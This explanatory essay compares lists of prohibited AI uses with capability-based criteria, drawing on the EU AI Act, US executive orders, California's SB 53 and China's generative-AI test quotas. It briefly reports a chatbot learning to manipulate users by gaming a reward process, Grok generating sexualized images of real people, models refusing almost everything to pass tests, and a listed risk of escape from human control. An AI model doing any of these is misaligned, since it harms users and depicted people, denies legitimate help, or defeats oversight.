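# Enumerated harm lists versus capability-based criteria for governing general-purpose AI

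## What the two approaches are and how to judge them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A government that regulates such models has two basic ways to define what its law covers. It can name particular uses of AI and forbid or restrict them, or it can cover every model that has some stated ability, regardless of how people use it.

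The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits specific uses of AI. For example, it forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes. This ban applies however capable the model is, and it doesn't affect an advanced model used only to draft contracts. The US government used a capability-based criterion in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the president signed on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, officials decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by measuring its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A model that did well enough on those tasks would be covered even if customers used it only to write advertisements. Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, whereas *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*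 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that testing under the American framework is voluntary.

### The basic terms

An enumerated list is a rule that covers only the items it names. The items can be prohibited uses of AI, pathogens in a laboratory law, or goods that need an export license. A capability criterion is a rule that covers any AI model able to do a stated thing, whatever its maker sells it for. Other fields have an equivalent, the function-based criterion, which covers anything that does a stated thing or leads to a stated outcome, whatever its name. A laboratory rule of that kind could cover every experiment likely to make a virus spread more easily between people, and nobody would need to name the virus in advance. (Biosecurity's own term for a disease-causing microbe or virus is "biological agent". An "AI agent" is something else entirely, a model that carries out tasks on its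 own.)

A catch-all clause extends a list to unlisted items that have a specified kind of purpose, user or effect. For example, an export law might not list ordinary pumps but still require a license to export one if the exporter knows that the buyer runs a chemical weapons plant.

Capability is hard to measure, so legislators often use a proxy, which is something easier to measure that stands in for it in law. The usual proxy for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. "Frontier model" is a legal category for the most advanced general-purpose models, and its definition varies between laws. California's SB 53 defines it by training compute, while Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capability. When the concern is human misuse, testers most want to know a model's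 uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it.

A technology is dual-use when it can be used for both harmless and harmful ends. In export law, these are usually civilian and military uses. Most of the AI capabilities that worry governments are dual-use. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair it and can also help a thief get in. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, and directs agencies to assess what advanced models could do for defense and offense.

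### Most real rules sit in between

Few rules are pure lists or pure criteria, and one statute can combine several kinds. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The Act puts extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", which is a capability criterion. It uses 10^25 operations of training compute as a proxy for those capabilities, but the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The Commission can publish a list of the models it has classified under the criterion, which informs companies without limiting which models it can add.

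The American Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered any model that was very good, or "could be easily modified" to become very good, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. It also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one, and Smith and colleagues noted that the EU would therefore require testing of a broader set of models. The phrase about easy modification extended the order to models that become dangerous only after someone alters them, but it left officials to decide what counted as easy.

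Executive Order 14409 is even more open-ended. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities", and a definition will probably come out of the classified process. Developers can't look up whether a given model is in scope, but they may ask the government.

### Why general-purpose AI makes the choice hard

Most regulated products have a built-in use. A breathalyzer does little besides measure alcohol on the breath, so a law on breathalyzers also governs what people do with them. A general-purpose model has no such built-in use. Its maker sells access, and the customer then decides the use by typing an instruction. If the customer runs a downloaded copy, the maker will probably never see that use.

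A list of forbidden uses mainly binds the people who deploy and use a model, and those who mean harm are the least likely to obey. The maker, who could test the model or hold it back, can truthfully say that it never offered the forbidden use. Drafters also have to anticipate each use. The AI Act tries to account for uses further down the supply chain. Smith and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model can become part of a "high-risk" system, which carries its own duties, and that model makers must give the companies building on their models the documentation those duties require.

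A capability criterion applies directly to the maker, before release. But a capability is not yet a harm, and because the capabilities in question are dual-use, the criterion also covers a great deal of legitimate work. The maker may not even know whether its model qualifies. Unlike a chemical company, which knows what it put in its product, an AI developer has to find out what its model can do after training it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that dangerous capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably during training, and that drawing out what a model can do takes deliberate work with prompts, tools and further training.

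### Three tests for a draft

Anyone drafting or judging a provision can assess it on coverage, evasion and administrability. Coverage is how well a rule's scope matches the harms its drafters have in mind. An over-inclusive rule catches harmless cases, and an under-inclusive rule misses harmful ones. Evasion means changing a product, label or company structure to fall outside a rule while the danger stays the same. Administrability is whether officials and regulated parties can apply a rule predictably with the staff, tests and time they have.

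These issues also arise in regulation outside AI. In the 1983 law review article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver asked how precise a regulation should be and divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have one well-understood meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if those people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

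Diver's example was a rule on when airline pilots must stop flying. One version grounds everyone at sixty. Everybody understands it, but it will ground many safe pilots and may keep some unsafe ones in the air. A second version grounds any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. That sounds like exactly what the policymaker wants, but two examiners could disagree about every pilot they see. A third version uses tables to combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors into disqualifying scores. The tables might sort pilots quite accurately, but they would be laborious to apply.

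Each of these rules has a close counterpart in AI law. The age limit corresponds to a training compute threshold, "unreasonable risk" to a bare capability criterion, and the tables to a long list of model tests, each with a pass mark. Diver also tried to fix the rules, but each fix left a problem or created a new one. Exempting the "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-old makes the age limit vague. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" makes it little clearer unless someone defines the factors and says how much weight each one gets. A drafter who adds "taking into account the model's autonomy, scale and access to tools" to a capability criterion should expect about the same small gain in clarity.

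Diver then sorted the consequences of precision into four kinds of cost, from which the three tests are drawn. The evasion test concerns compliance, including what people spend on avoiding the rule. The coverage test concerns over- and under-inclusiveness. The administrability test combines the cost of making the rule with the cost of applying it.

The article also suggests a simple way to test a draft rule, which is to ask a sample of the people who will live under it to apply it to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with each other indicates transparency, how often they agree with the drafter indicates congruence, and how long they take indicates accessibility. Diver thought these measures "at best only expensive proxies" for the real values. Still, if a dozen engineers split evenly over whether a draft criterion covers their own company's model, it's better to learn that before the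 vote.

Whether a rule should favor clarity or a close fit depends on its purpose. Diver observed that policymakers write prohibitions more transparently than licensing standards, and thought they had good reason. A prohibition has to guide a large public that will never talk to an official. Licensing requires a prediction about something big and complicated, made for a small number of applicants with a lot at stake, so a closer fit is worth some loss of clarity. If he is right, bans on uses of AI should lean toward named items, and rules that decide which models get a government review can be more open. A less flattering explanation for open wording is that legislatures have many members who disagree, and vague formulas are the easiest to agree on.

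In October 2026, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the American framework under the new order as licensing in all but name, and reported that the government had still not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Diver accepted that agencies may keep their internal guidance loose, since trained, supervised staff need less detail. But he noted that courts demand more clarity when that guidance also governs outsiders, as with the plans that tell inspectors what to inspect. A secret benchmark that decides which companies' models the government reviews looks much like such a plan, even in a voluntary scheme.

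### What each approach costs

The best-known economic analysis of this choice is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit, the lawmaker does this beforehand. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court or official does it after the driver has acted. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply than standards, and which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the question comes up.

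As an invented example, suppose an enumerated list takes 100 units of work to write, because the drafters must research every entry, and 1 unit to apply to each case. A general criterion takes 10 units to write and 4 per case, because each time somebody has to argue about what it means. For *n* cases, the list takes 100 + *n* units and the criterion takes 10 + 4*n*. The two are equal at 30 cases, and above that the list takes less work.

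Lists go out of date, though. If this one needs two revisions at 30 each, its cost becomes 160 + *n* and the break-even point rises to 50.

| Cases | List, never revised | List, revised twice | General criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 170 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 190 | 130 |
| 50 | 150 | 210 | 210 |
| 100 | 200 | 260 | 410 |

On these figures, each revision raises the break-even point by ten cases. If the list needs revising every year, it must save at least 30 a year in application costs to cover the revisions, and with ten or fewer cases a year it never recovers its higher starting cost.

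A "case" here is any occasion on which someone has to work out whether the law applies to them, including when a company's lawyer decides that it doesn't. A ban on a workplace use of AI creates cases for a very large number of employers, while a rule on frontier models creates them for very few developers. Schuett and colleagues counted only a handful in 2024. By this calculation, lists tend to work better for uses and criteria for models, as Diver's comparison of prohibitions and licenses also suggested. The conclusion depends on the cost assumed for each case. If applying the criterion means weeks of laboratory testing for every model, a cost of 4 per case is far too low.

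The example also pairs the list with Kaplow's rule and the criterion with his standard, but that pairing doesn't always hold. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A capability criterion that names its test and pass mark in advance is a rule in his sense, and a list can contain a standard, such as an entry for "harmful manipulation".

### What the arithmetic leaves out

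Kaplow's article goes further than the sum above, which counts only the cost of writing and applying the law and assumes that every case is decided correctly. Suppose the unrevised list handles 100 cases and so saves 210 against the criterion. If it also gets five more cases wrong, and each mistake costs society 50, the total loss of 250 exceeds the saving. For some of the harms that capability criteria address, such as help with a biological weapon, the harm from one missed model could exceed any conceivable saving on lawyers. But a broader criterion does not necessarily lead to fewer errors. Diver described the choice as one between errors of misspecification, where the drafter drew the line in the wrong place, and errors of misapplication, where officials misread a vague line. An open criterion removes errors of misspecification but gives officials more room to misapply the law.

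Evasion is missing as well. People rearrange their affairs to get around simple commands, and Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives tax law as the standard example. Diver seems to hold the opposite view, that precise rules reduce evasion, but the two are discussing different behavior. A precise rule makes it harder to break the law and get away with it, since violations are easy to prove. It also shows people exactly how far they can go without breaking it. A developer who trains a model slightly under a compute threshold, for example, has not violated the rule. Vague criteria have a different weakness, because a developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does and can use that knowledge in any dispute over what the criteria require.

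The remaining omission is deterrence. A law does most of its good by influencing what companies decide to build, before any case arises. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule they can look up than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. If a law uses an undefined term like "advanced cyber capabilities", a cautious developer may hold back a harmless model while a bolder developer releases a dangerous one.

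### Principles and rules for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues apply this older debate to frontier AI, using the terms "principles" and "rules". A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. They expect rules to give companies more certainty and to be easier to enforce, but also to become outdated quickly and to encourage box-ticking or gaming, as in the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal. They expect principles to last longer but cost more to enforce. They also say that principles are usually neither over- nor under-inclusive, which is too generous if Diver is right about misapplication.

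In their view, each requirement can have its own degree of detail, which can differ between the statute, the regulations under it and voluntary technical standards, so lawmakers don't have to pick a side. They would set an upper limit on detail by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. Who should supply the detail then depends on expertise, how often the detail will need updating, the incentives of whoever writes it, and whether anyone can oversee them.

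Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper. They concluded that the requirements for most of them should stay abstract for now. For instance, they would not yet write capability thresholds into law, because attempts to set them were new, the science of testing was immature, and experts disagreed about which safeguards suit which capability. Reporting was an exception, since a law could already specify what information developers must hand over about their models. They recommend starting with high-level principles, having regulators and outside parties closely supervise how companies meet them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving toward rules as good practice settles.

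That advice rests on seven stated assumptions: risks are poorly understood and changing, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, regulators lack expertise and information, regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. If any of these is wrong, a more rules-heavy approach might be better, according to the paper, and one option given there is to "enumerate specific capabilities that models are not allowed to have". That would be an enumerated list of capabilities, so choosing to regulate capabilities rather than uses does not determine how detailed a law should be.

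Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulation began with specific requirements and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and yet seemed overly burdensome. Schuett and colleagues caution that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators started out knowing less. Urgently building expertise is probably the most essential part of their proposal, because a regulator who can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one would have to accept the developer's interpretation of the principles.

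## Writing and amending a list of prohibited uses

Diver thought that prohibitions should be written more plainly than licensing standards. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has forbidden a list of AI practices since February 2025, is a good place to see how far a legislature managed it. The original list had eight entries:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
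- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
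- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement

Several entries have exceptions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Each ban except the last, which covers only use, applies to placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service (supplying it for its first use) and using it. Officials can therefore act against both the "provider" that supplies a system and the "deployer" that uses it in its work.

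### Harmful manipulation

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) splits the manipulation entry into four conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The distorted behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the changed behavior and the harm.

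The Act does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, so the Commission explains them with examples. An image flashed too quickly for a viewer to notice is subliminal. Background audio that raises a user's anxiety is manipulative, and so are messages that use personal data to exploit someone's weaknesses. A chatbot that presents false information to change what a person does uses a deceptive technique.

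The purpose element changed during drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behavior, so a regulator would have had to prove a purpose. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm summary, gives an April 2023 version that added manipulative and deceptive techniques and covered any system with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behavior. The final Act kept both changes.

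The word "effect" is important for chatbots because they can manipulate people without anyone having planned it. According to the European Commission, this can happen when the training data contains many instances of manipulation, or when the model learns to game a training process that rewards answers people rate highly. But "purposefully" also stayed in the text, so the Commission had to reconcile the two words. It did so by treating "merely incidental" manipulation as outside the ban, provided that the company took appropriate precautions where significant harm was likely. A drafter who wants to cover unintended effects should check that no other word in the same sentence still requires a purpose.

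The harm threshold probably excludes more cases than any other element. Suppose a shopping assistant lies that a discount ends in ten minutes, and a customer buys headphones she would not otherwise have bought. The deception changed her decision, but buying a pair of headphones is hardly significant harm, so only consumer law is likely to help her. If the assistant persuades a pensioner to put his savings into a fraudulent scheme, the ban probably applies. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, also includes harms that accumulate over time (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The threshold protects ordinary advertising from very large fines, but it requires a regulator to prove harm (or its likelihood) and causation as well as the lie.

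### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The ban on inferring emotions has far fewer elements: one function, two settings (work and education) and an exception for medical or safety reasons. A European Commission question-and-answer page gives monitoring a pilot's tiredness as an example of the exception. Apart from that exception, the entry has no test of purpose, effect or harm, so an employer who uses a banned system breaks the law even if they mean well and hurt nobody.

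The Act's ban on emotion-reading software at work resembles the rule Diver discusses that grounds every pilot at sixty. Employers can understand it without a lawyer, but it only roughly matches the concern behind it. It forbids the software in a call center even if all the staff like it, while a shop that reads its customers' faces falls under the Act's lighter rules for high-risk uses.

### Applying the bans to general-purpose systems

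Article 5 doesn't mention general-purpose AI, but the Commission's guidelines apply it to every AI system, whether the system has one purpose or many. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an early 2026 analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the guidelines apply Article 5 to general-purpose *systems* rather than models. The system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the underlying component that it runs on.

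The Commission divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Deployers must not use a system in a forbidden way or bypass its safeguards. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be directly used in a forbidden way, and they should build in feasible, proportionate safeguards against misuse they can foresee. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, the Commission's examples of measures to take before release include safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and clear information.

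A provider can do much less about emotion recognition. A general-purpose system that detects anger in a voice can't determine whether the speaker is at work or whether a medical exception applies. The Commission suggests that the provider forbid the use in its terms and explain the restriction in its instructions. The provider should act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking the rule, but the Commission doesn't want it to monitor its customers generally. How the ban works therefore varies from entry to entry. A provider can help prevent harm that arises in the conversation itself, but it may only be able to set contract terms when the harm depends on where the system is used.

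None of this guidance is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, and that member states were dividing enforcement among many bodies. Ireland's bill, for example, assigns financial services cases to the central bank, workplace cases to an employment body, and some online platform cases to the media regulator. The lack of cases could mean that companies are obeying or that nobody is checking, but either way, companies still have no rulings on phrases like "significant harm".

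### The separate list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists uses that are legal but carry extra duties, such as risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area includes specific uses, such as filtering job applications or judging creditworthiness. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

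Under the Act, a system is on this list if its provider intends it for a listed use, as shown by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is easy to administer because officials can start with those documents, but it also gives the provider of a general-purpose system a lot of control over its own legal position. A business that puts such a system to a listed use becomes a provider itself and takes on the duties. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but under the Omnibus it does not have to if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms is therefore enough to remove this obligation, and an employer that still uses the provider's chatbot to sort job applications has to meet the duties alone.

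The Commission can amend Annex III by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it may add a use that falls within one of the existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It must weigh eleven criteria, including whether the system has already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out, how easily anyone can reverse the outcome, and the system's benefits. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object to an amendment and can extend that by another three.

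The condition about existing areas limits the Commission considerably. The Commission could probably add software that ranks prospective tenants, since access to essential private services is already an area. Companion chatbots for teenagers don't obviously fit any of the eight areas, so adding them would probably take new legislation, however strong the evidence of harm. Article 5 is even harder to change because the Commission can't amend it by delegated act, so every new prohibition has to go through Parliament and the Council. That seems right for a ban with such large fines, but it means the list can't change quickly unless politicians want it to.

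### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated each product according to its intended purpose, as EU product safety law usually does. A provider would check its system's purpose against the lists. The proposal had no category for a model without a particular purpose. Annex III covered the seller of a CV-sorting tool, for example, but not the developer of the language model inside it.

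The Council and Parliament tried to fix this in different ways. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted days after ChatGPT came out, added a part on general-purpose AI systems. Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on the makers of "foundation models". In December 2023, negotiators settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, Chapter V. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the chapter began to apply on August 2, 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2, on the Act's scope, now names providers of general-purpose models alongside providers of AI systems.

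Chapter V of the EU AI Act requires all makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies by their "high-impact capabilities", have further duties. The European Commission's examples of these models' risks include help with biological or chemical attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. None of the eight prohibitions in Article 5 was aimed at those risks. Adding "using AI to build a biological weapon" to them would have achieved little, since that is already a serious crime. The legislators needed to place duties on developers instead, and those duties did not fit in a list organized by intended use.

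### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, prompted it to make sexualized images of real people. News outlets reported that some of the people depicted were minors. Article 5 of the EU AI Act did not list this practice, and regulators mostly relied on other laws. French prosecutors opened an investigation, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom treated Grok as subject to design duties under the Online Safety Act, and authorities in countries including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and India put pressure on X. The company blocked certain prompts in some countries.

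*Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, argued that the episode showed why acting on content alone fails. Platform law has generally assumed that platforms supply tools and users make the content, so the remedy is to remove the post and punish the user. Grok, however, made the images itself. Deleting one image doesn't prevent the next, so moderators have to keep removing new versions of the same harm as long as the capability stays available. Blocking by country doesn't solve the problem either, because a person elsewhere can generate a picture of a British woman that reaches Britain within minutes.

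The article therefore proposed that regulators govern capabilities at the level of the model. It answered the objection that image generation is dual-use by arguing that explosives also have legitimate uses, yet nobody allows them in consumer products. It suggested that regulators could treat malware, impersonation, targeted disinformation and instructions for dangerous substances the same way.

European lawmakers already had a suitable bill before them, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal left Article 5 unchanged. Early in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, several groups in Parliament and several governments proposed adding bans on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* gives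 the date of the provisional deal, and the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, gives the later dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus, with no change to Article 5 |
| Turn of 2026 | Grok image scandal |
| Early 2026 | Parliamentary groups and governments propose new bans |
| May 7, 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
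| July 8, 2026 | Date of the final regulation |
| July 24, 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| December 2, 2026 | The two new prohibitions begin to apply |

The bans applied about eleven months after the scandal. It would presumably have taken longer if a bill had not already been under way.

### What the two new prohibitions cover

The first addition, point (ba), concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies where there is no "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from the person. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. National law may provide a defense for activities such as police investigations and safeguard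 testing.

Read alone, those words could forbid many image generators, since a determined user might get such a picture out of almost any of them. A new paragraph, 1a, therefore narrows both bans. A provider breaks them if making the material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps. A provider also breaks them if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. For intimate images, paragraph 1b also excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity, such as brightening a photograph.

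European Union lawmakers also answered the argument for governing capabilities, though without mentioning the article. They stated in a recital that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, and listed lawful products that may depend on such capabilities, including virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations. But a provider can't put a system on the market without adequate safeguards, which could include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs.

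For a hosted chatbot, the two positions are close, because Just Security asked for controls at the point of generation and the new bans effectively require them. The bans also name "capabilities" among the things that can bring a system into scope, so the list of prohibited practices includes a capability test, but only for one kind of harm.

The critics' argument is stronger for downloadable models. Anyone with a copy can alter it, and if the alteration counts as "significant technical modification", the original provider isn't responsible for the result. The capability then stays available whatever the provider did before release. Lawyers will probably argue first about how much retraining is "significant". The bans also cover only systems on the EU market or in use there, so a provider might comply by blocking prompts in Europe while people elsewhere continue to make images of Europeans.

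The safeguard test also makes the list less clear. It is unclear whether a forbidden image that a chatbot produces once in ten thousand hostile attempts is a "reproducible outcome". The recital refers to "state-of-the-art" measures, which gives regulators a benchmark, but that benchmark will change as the technology does. The Omnibus does simplify enforcement by giving the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

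The amendment doesn't change how the law treats the other capabilities that the article named. If a scandal over cloned voices or AI-written malware comes next, legislators will have to decide whether to amend the list again. Just Security attributed the speed of the reaction to an existing consensus that child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are harmful. Legislators can probably extend a list most quickly when people already agree that the new entry belongs on it.

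### China's list of risks and its test quotas

China's standard for generative AI attaches numbers to its list. The current text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is formally a recommended standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect on November 1, 2025. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft as a supporting document for the 2023 Interim Measures, which directly govern these services. The standard mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, and helps officials with filing, registration and testing.

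The standard lists 31 risks in what a service generates, rather than in how its customers use it. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list includes using someone's likeness without permission, which would cover much of what Grok produced. Four of the five groups end with an "other" item, which leaves the list open to risks it doesn't name. It doesn't mention help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although "endangering national security" could include both.

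To test a service, its provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and updates them at least monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the 5 percent limit, a provider could pass the other tests with a model that refused almost everything.

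These quotas are easy to apply, since a provider can count its results and know whether it passes. But the minimums account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions (17 × 50 plus 14 × 20), and the provider can choose the topics of the other 870. Suppose it uses the minimum of 20 questions for each of the 12 commercial and personal-rights risks, and its model fails every question on nine of them. That is 180 bad answers, so if the model answers everything else acceptably, it scores 91 percent and passes. The refusal test might not reveal the problem, because it has to cover only the first 17 risks. A drafter who copies this approach should set a minimum score for each risk as well as for the overall average.

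A provider that assesses itself also writes its own questions, so it can make the test easier. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were unsure how enforceable the stricter measures would be, given how intensely Chinese AI companies compete.

### The case for listing uses

The most familiar argument for a list is fair notice. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act, especially when the fines are heavy. The emotion recognition entry gives that notice. The manipulation entry gives much less, and the Commission needed more than 130 pages of guidelines to explain the original eight bans. The high-risk list has the same problem. The Commission was still drafting guidance on which systems belonged there when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A list therefore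 gives fair notice only if its entries are concrete. Even so, an employer can learn more about what the law covers from "harmful manipulation" and a set of published examples than a developer can from a capability threshold that the government keeps secret.

Supporters of use-based rules also argue that these rules leave researchers free. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and the European Commission confirms that a developer may experiment with techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. This is an advantage because people who build defenses against manipulation have to study it. But the boundary of the exemption is not entirely clear. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act exempts development but regulates putting a system into service, and the Commission's guidelines count "in-house development" as putting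 a system into service.

The exemption also has a drawback. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, a thief could steal it before its release, and a ban on certain uses wouldn't protect it. Chapter V requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so the EU evidently didn't want to rely on such bans alone for those models.

The strongest argument for listing prohibited uses is that some harms depend on context. A model that ranks written answers can help a teacher choose examples for a class or help an employer reject applicants, but only the employer's use can deny someone a job because of their age or sex. Emotion recognition can oppress workers, yet an autistic person might choose to use it at home. A capability test can't distinguish between two uses of the same model. The European Commission similarly explains that some deployers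 must do their own assessments because certain risks to fundamental rights become fully clear only when one knows how and where the system is in use.

However, context doesn't explain all discrimination, because a model may learn a bias in training and carry it into every product that companies build on it. The Omnibus lets developers of any AI model, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to find and correct certain biases, but it doesn't require them to look. For a hiring tool, a use-based rule puts the duty on the company that knows how the tool will affect applicants, but perhaps only the model's developer can remove the cause. Context also matters much less for information such as working instructions for a more contagious virus, which are dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

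## Writing a capability criterion into law

When information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, it makes sense to regulate a model's ability to supply it. The drafter must then specify which ability, how much of it is too much, and who decides. The EU, the US government and California answered these questions differently.

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
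| Key term | "high-impact capabilities" | "covered frontier model" | "catastrophic risk" |
| Basis of the definition | comparison with the most advanced models | a classified test of cyber capability | three kinds of conduct plus a harm threshold |
| Who applies it | the developer and the Commission | the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | the developer |
| Main consequence | duties to assess and reduce risks | voluntary government access before release | duties to publish safety plans and reports |

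### The EU's comparison with the best models

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't name any task, and its threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

Under Article 51, a model enters the category if an evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model above the 10^25 compute threshold is presumed to belong there, but according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, its developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

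Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself. Some criteria concern the model's abilities, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Others concern its size, training data and training compute. The rest concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission also considers the number of end users. A fairly ordinary model could therefore attract the Commission's attention because many companies depend on it. Reach doesn't measure capability, but it is a reasonable criterion if the worry is that one fault could spread through thousands of products.

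A relative definition doesn't go out of date the way a fixed number does. Maldonado wants Congress to adopt a similar "dynamic" definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would write it and update it regularly. She wants the category it defines to stay small and focused on the frontier.

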